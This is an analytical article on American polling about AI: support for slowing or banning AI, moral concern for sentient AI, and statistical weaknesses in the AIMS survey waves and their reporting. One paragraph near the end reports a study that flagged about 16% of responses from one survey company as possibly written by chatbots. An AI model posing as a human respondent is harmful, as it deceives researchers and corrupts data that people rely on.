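Polls from September 2026 suggest that Americans prefer slowing AI to stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found this preference. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose among four options for what US AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

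The difference between Quinnipiac's 30% and the 62.9% who would have banned smarter-than-human AI in 2023 may reflect how the questions were asked rather than a fall in support. AIMS asked about each ban separately, so a person who wanted AI to slow down could agree with a ban, regulation, or both. Quinnipiac made people pick the option closest to their view, and many who would accept a ban probably chose the milder option. If everyone in the "stop" group supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, about seven in ten of the "slow down" group would also have to support it to reach the AIMS figure. That seems possible, since such a ban would still let companies work on other kinds of AI.

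Support for a halt can depend heavily on a poll's format. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, reported in its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Many people must have supported both, since the shares total far more than 100%. The institute wants a pause and may have chosen questions that favour one, but its pause figure is close to the AIMS figure from 2023. Both are about twice the share who chose to stop when Quinnipiac offered a milder alternative.

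The two bans are also worded differently. Quinnipiac's "stop" option covers powerful AI in general and lasts only until a safety evaluation, while the AIMS ban covers AI smarter than humans and has no end date. The polls are also separated by three years of AI progress, so comparing them can't show whether support for bans has fallen. The figures also measure different kinds of support. The AIMS figure is closer to the share who would accept a ban, and Quinnipiac's to the share who would choose a halt over a slowdown.

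### Advice for policymakers

Anthis and colleagues conclude that governments should put safety first, as they think the European Union's AI Act does, and that public concern casts doubt on efforts to speed AI up. They also want politicians to learn more about AI and involve the public in decisions about it. Sentience Institute argues that strong proposals have a relatively good chance of success because the public may be more open to disruptive measures than people commonly assume.

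Nobody seems to have published a direct objection to this advice. The main reservations come from the researchers. Sentience Institute warns that policies much stricter or looser than the public wants could provoke a backlash. It also wants more research before anyone bases policy on public support for banning hybrids and enhanced humans, since that support may reflect prejudice or a general fear of advanced AI.

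The Quinnipiac result is a further reason for caution about bans. A politician who read only the AIMS figures might expect most voters to demand a halt, but many would be satisfied with something milder. The case for safety rules is stronger. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, while 9% were opposed. But slower development is hardly a drawback for the many Americans who already think AI is moving too fast. It would be a harder test to ask whether they would still support the rules if it meant waiting longer for a new medicine or falling behind China.

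## How far can the figures and trends be trusted?

Most AIMS answers barely changed between 2021 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out in between. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices from the two main waves and found only nine statistically significant changes. Americans felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in it and reported more exposure to news and stories about it. They also thought AI was more likely to become sentient within 100 years and showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots.

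The team corrected for the number of comparisons, because about five in 93 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if opinion had not changed. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if opinion had not changed. The standard correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For nine results to count as significant, the ninth-smallest has to be no more than 9/93 of 5%, or about 0.005. To reach that level, a percentage near 50% has to move by about 6 points. AIMS could easily miss a real shift of 4 or 5 points, so the lack of significant changes doesn't prove that opinion stood still.

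### Did moral concern rise?

Anthis and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 conference paper that mind perception and moral concern "significantly increased" in 2023. Their examples were the 71% who thought sentient AI deserved respect and the 38% who supported legal rights for it. But the first figure had fallen since 2021, and the second had hardly changed.

| Statement | Main 2021 | Main 2023 | Change in points |
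|---|---|---|---|
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |
| I support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | +3.8 |
| I support legal rights for sentient AI | 37.2% | 37.7% | +0.5 |
| Sentient AI deserves to be in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% | −3.7 |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 74.9% | 71.1% | −3.8 |

Belief that a sentient AI already exists was also flat. The rise in moral concern comes from separate questions, in which people rate how much concern they should show for particular kinds of AI. Of these kinds, Pauketat and colleagues singled out only animal-like companion robots as showing a significant increase in 2023.

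The wording may explain why answers to the two sets of questions changed differently. The general statements are mostly about "sentient" AI, so respondents have already been told that it can suffer. When they rated particular kinds of AI, they weren't told whether it could suffer. If ChatGPT made machines seem more mindlike, people might show more concern for ordinary AI without changing their view of an AI that has feelings by definition. But then concern should have grown most for "complex language algorithms". It did rise for them, but not significantly, and the clearest rise was for robot pets.

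### Checking the rise in mind perception

The evidence that people saw more mind in AI is stronger for thinking than for feeling. Anthis and colleagues give an average rating for "having feelings" of 33.7 out of 100 in 2021 and 36.5 in 2023, with standard errors (a measure of the uncertainty in each average) of 0.870 and 0.919. In a simple comparison of two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

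√(0.870² + 0.919²) ≈ 1.27.

The rise of 2.8 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. On its own, this would be significant at the 5% level, but it would not be after correcting for 93 comparisons.

Anthis and colleagues report a much smaller p-value, below 0.001. For a rise of 2.8 points to produce that value, the standard error of the difference would have to be about 0.85 or less, which is smaller than the standard error of either wave alone. They used generalised linear models, which include ordinary regression. Such a model could give a different result if it adjusted for who was in each sample or handled the weights differently. No explanation of the discrepancy seems to have been published, but Pauketat and colleagues have made the data and R code public, so another researcher could look for one.

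For "thinking analytically", the same simple test gives a difference about four times its standard error, with a p-value well below 0.001, so the rise is hard to attribute to chance. But each wave asked about the AI that existed that year, and AI had become better at analysis by 2023. The public may have noticed that improvement rather than become more generous in how they judged machines.

Mind perception may also have fallen since 2023. The four capacities in the index averaged about 48.6 that year, but Pauketat and colleagues report 45.6 for the national sample in 2024. The 2024 figure is unweighted, which could explain a little of the drop. The drop is about as large as the earlier rise in "having feelings", so 2023 could have been a temporary peak.

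### Support for banning sentient AI

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI has risen in every main wave, but the highest figure comes from the supplement.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 57.7% |
| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 61.5% |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 69.5% |
| Main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 66% |

The rise between the first two main waves could be chance. Anthis and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.046, which becomes 0.10 after correction. The total rise of 8 points from 2021 to 2024 is more convincing, since its margin of error is just under 5 points if about one in six people had no opinion each time, as in 2021.

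However, support differed by 8 points between two surveys that the team ran with the same wording within a few months of each other in 2023. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. One possible cause is that most people in the supplement answered after the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement in late May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

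The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. People who took Sentience Institute's supplement had answered questions about AI risk before they reached the ban, while the main survey places the ban among statements about protecting sentient AI. If news had pushed support up to 69.5% by the summer, some of that support must have disappeared by late 2024. Question order could explain the gap without such a reversal, which fits the steady climb across the three main waves. Only an experiment that gave each order to a random half of one sample could settle which explanation is right.

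Either way, the 69.5% figure shouldn't be treated as part of a trend with the main waves. Anthis and colleagues nevertheless use 69% in their abstract, alongside figures on respect and legal rights that come from a different group of people in the main survey. *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, a Sentience Institute press release, combines the figures in the same way. It also reports a significant rise in support for bans on sentience-related technologies, but the 2023 report lists that rise among the changes that were not significant.

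### Did the forecast for sentient AI get shorter?

The drop in Americans' forecast for sentient AI from ten years to five is doubtful because the team swapped two answer codes between the waves. A 0 meant "never" in 2021 and "already" in 2023.

Someone who believes AI is already sentient will naturally think of sentient AI as zero years away. If that person typed 0 in 2021 without reading the codes carefully, the team would have recorded the answer as "never" and left it out of the median. In 2023, the same answer counted as zero years and pulled the median down.

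Suppose nine people type 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50. Under the 2023 codes, all nine count and the median is 5. Under the 2021 codes, the two zeros drop out and the median is 10. Most respondents presumably followed the instructions, but this invented example shows how the forecast could halve without anyone changing their mind. Anyone who typed 0 to mean "never" in 2023 would have been counted as believing that sentient AI had already arrived, which would also have shortened that year's forecast.

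The publications also give conflicting accounts of how timelines changed. The 2023 report gives a median of ten years for 2021 and five for 2023, but says the median shortened by three years, which would put the 2021 figure at eight. It says the change was not statistically significant, whereas the press release says that two questions showed significantly shorter timelines.

The question about the next 100 years, which did not use the codes, is better evidence that expectations changed. The likelihood people gave rose significantly, but we can infer little from this about whether they expect sentient AI in five years or fifty.

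### Would a different sample give different answers?

In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 people on Prolific as well as to the usual national sample, called the Ipsos sample. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for banning sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the Ipsos sample, a larger difference than the change between any two consecutive main waves.

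The team used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity, and political affiliation. The respondents still differed from Americans as a whole. Only 6% had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 39% in the census figures, and less than 1% had not finished high school. Compared with the Ipsos sample, they were more liberal and more often non-religious (36% versus 22%).

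Those differences explain surprisingly little. The researchers used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part explained by the groups' make-up and an unexplained part. To calculate the first part, it multiplies the difference between the groups on each trait by that trait's usual effect on the answer, then adds up the results. For instance, if people who read a lot about AI tend to see more mind in it, a group with more such readers should score higher by a predictable amount.

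| Index | Scale | Ipsos | Prolific | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 0–100 | 45.6 | 40.6 | −44% |
| Moral concern for kinds of AI | 1–5 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 4% |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 1–7 | 3.98 | 3.79 | −120% |
| Caution (support for bans) | 1–7 | 4.82 | 4.51 | 8% |
| Support for protecting sentient AI | 1–7 | 3.81 | 3.58 | −111% |
| Perceived threat | 1–7 | 4.72 | 4.47 | −40% |

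A negative share means the make-up of the groups predicts a gap in the opposite direction. For mind perception, the model predicts that Prolific users would score about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, mainly because they had more exposure to AI. They scored 5 points lower, so about 7.2 points remain unexplained. On the caution index, the measured traits account for only about 0.02 of the 0.31-point gap.

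The comparison is not exact because the team weighted the Ipsos sample on six traits but the Prolific sample only on age, sex, and race and ethnicity. The 57% is therefore not adjusted for education or income, though the decomposition suggests that adjusting for income would slightly widen the gap in caution. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to make Prolific results nationally representative by adjusting for demographics.

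This finding also weakens the case for trusting the AIMS national sample, which rests largely on how well the sample matches the census. If demographics explain so little of the difference between two samples, a good match is weak evidence that a sample's attitudes match the public's. The Ipsos respondents are also volunteers from commercial panels, and they may differ from other Americans in ways that nobody measured. Nobody can say which sample is closer to the truth, because there is no official count of how many people want to ban sentient AI.

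Pauketat conceded much of this in an online reply about the report. She said that different online samples might contain unknown biases, and pointed readers to a discussion of the issue by a researcher at Prolific. She would not call either source better and described the choice as a trade-off, estimating that Ipsos costs 40–50% more and takes about twice as long. She also says, in a customer case study that Prolific published, that her team trusts the platform to provide "valid, high-quality data", and she credits its vetting of participants.

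Prolific users may read questions more carefully than members of a broader panel but be less typical of the country. The table gives some reason to suspect a difference of this kind, because the Ipsos sample scored higher on everything, including moral concern and threat. That could be because its members were more inclined to agree with statements and choose high numbers, or because they had stronger feelings about AI. Asking both groups the same questions in opposite wordings would help to separate the two explanations.

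Adding other panels after 2021 could also distort the trends. If the mix of respondents changed in ways the weights don't correct, some of the differences between waves may reflect who answered rather than changes in opinion.

A newer concern is that chatbots may be answering some surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of several survey companies. The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from one company as possibly written by a chatbot. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Nothing links the company with the flagged responses to AIMS, and the 2021 wave came before ChatGPT. But a modern chatbot could easily pass an attention check that asks respondents to choose "Agree", so later AIMS waves will probably need better protection.

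### What people mean when they agree

Acquiescence bias affects the levels in AIMS more than the trends. If it inflates every wave by the same amount, it cancels out in comparisons between them. In the supplement, averaging the normal and reversed statements about regulation lowered support by about 4 points. A similar correction would lower support for a ban on sentient AI in Main 2023 from 61.5% to between 57% and 58%, still a majority of those with an opinion. But the bias could be larger for questions about sentient AI, which people have thought about less than regulation.

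Pauketat and colleagues raised the problem of acquiescence in their 2022 report on the first wave, along with the possibility that people gave answers that made them look kind. They were somewhat reassured that respondents also saw AI as threatening and thought it should be subservient to humans. This is a fair reply to the worry about looking kind, but it doesn't address acquiescence, because people also expressed those harsher views by agreeing with statements.

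Some of the wording also makes disagreement difficult. Few people would reject the statement that torturing something capable of suffering is wrong. A person who thinks machines can never feel anything might still agree that torturing one would be wrong if it could suffer. The researchers acknowledge that the questions probably imply that sentient AI is possible. They offered a "no opinion" button partly for this reason, and avoided "if" questions because people might interpret a hypothetical differently as circumstances change.

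Keeping the survey's wording fixed makes the waves easier to compare, but what people picture when they read "robots/AIs" can still change. A respondent in 2021 may have pictured a humanoid robot from a film, and one in 2024 a chatbot on a phone.

People can also agree with a survey statement without making any sacrifice. In 2021, about three-quarters of those with an opinion said that sentient AI deserved respect, but few people were willing to consider joining a demonstration against its mistreatment. Even that question was only about what people would consider doing, so AIMS can't show how many would accept higher prices or give up a useful product to protect an AI.

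All AIMS respondents live in the United States, and there is little reason to assume that people elsewhere would answer the same way. In 2021, belief that artificial beings can have spirits predicted moral consideration more strongly and consistently than the general tendency to see human qualities in things. The team based its questions about that belief partly on research in Japan, which the survey has never covered.
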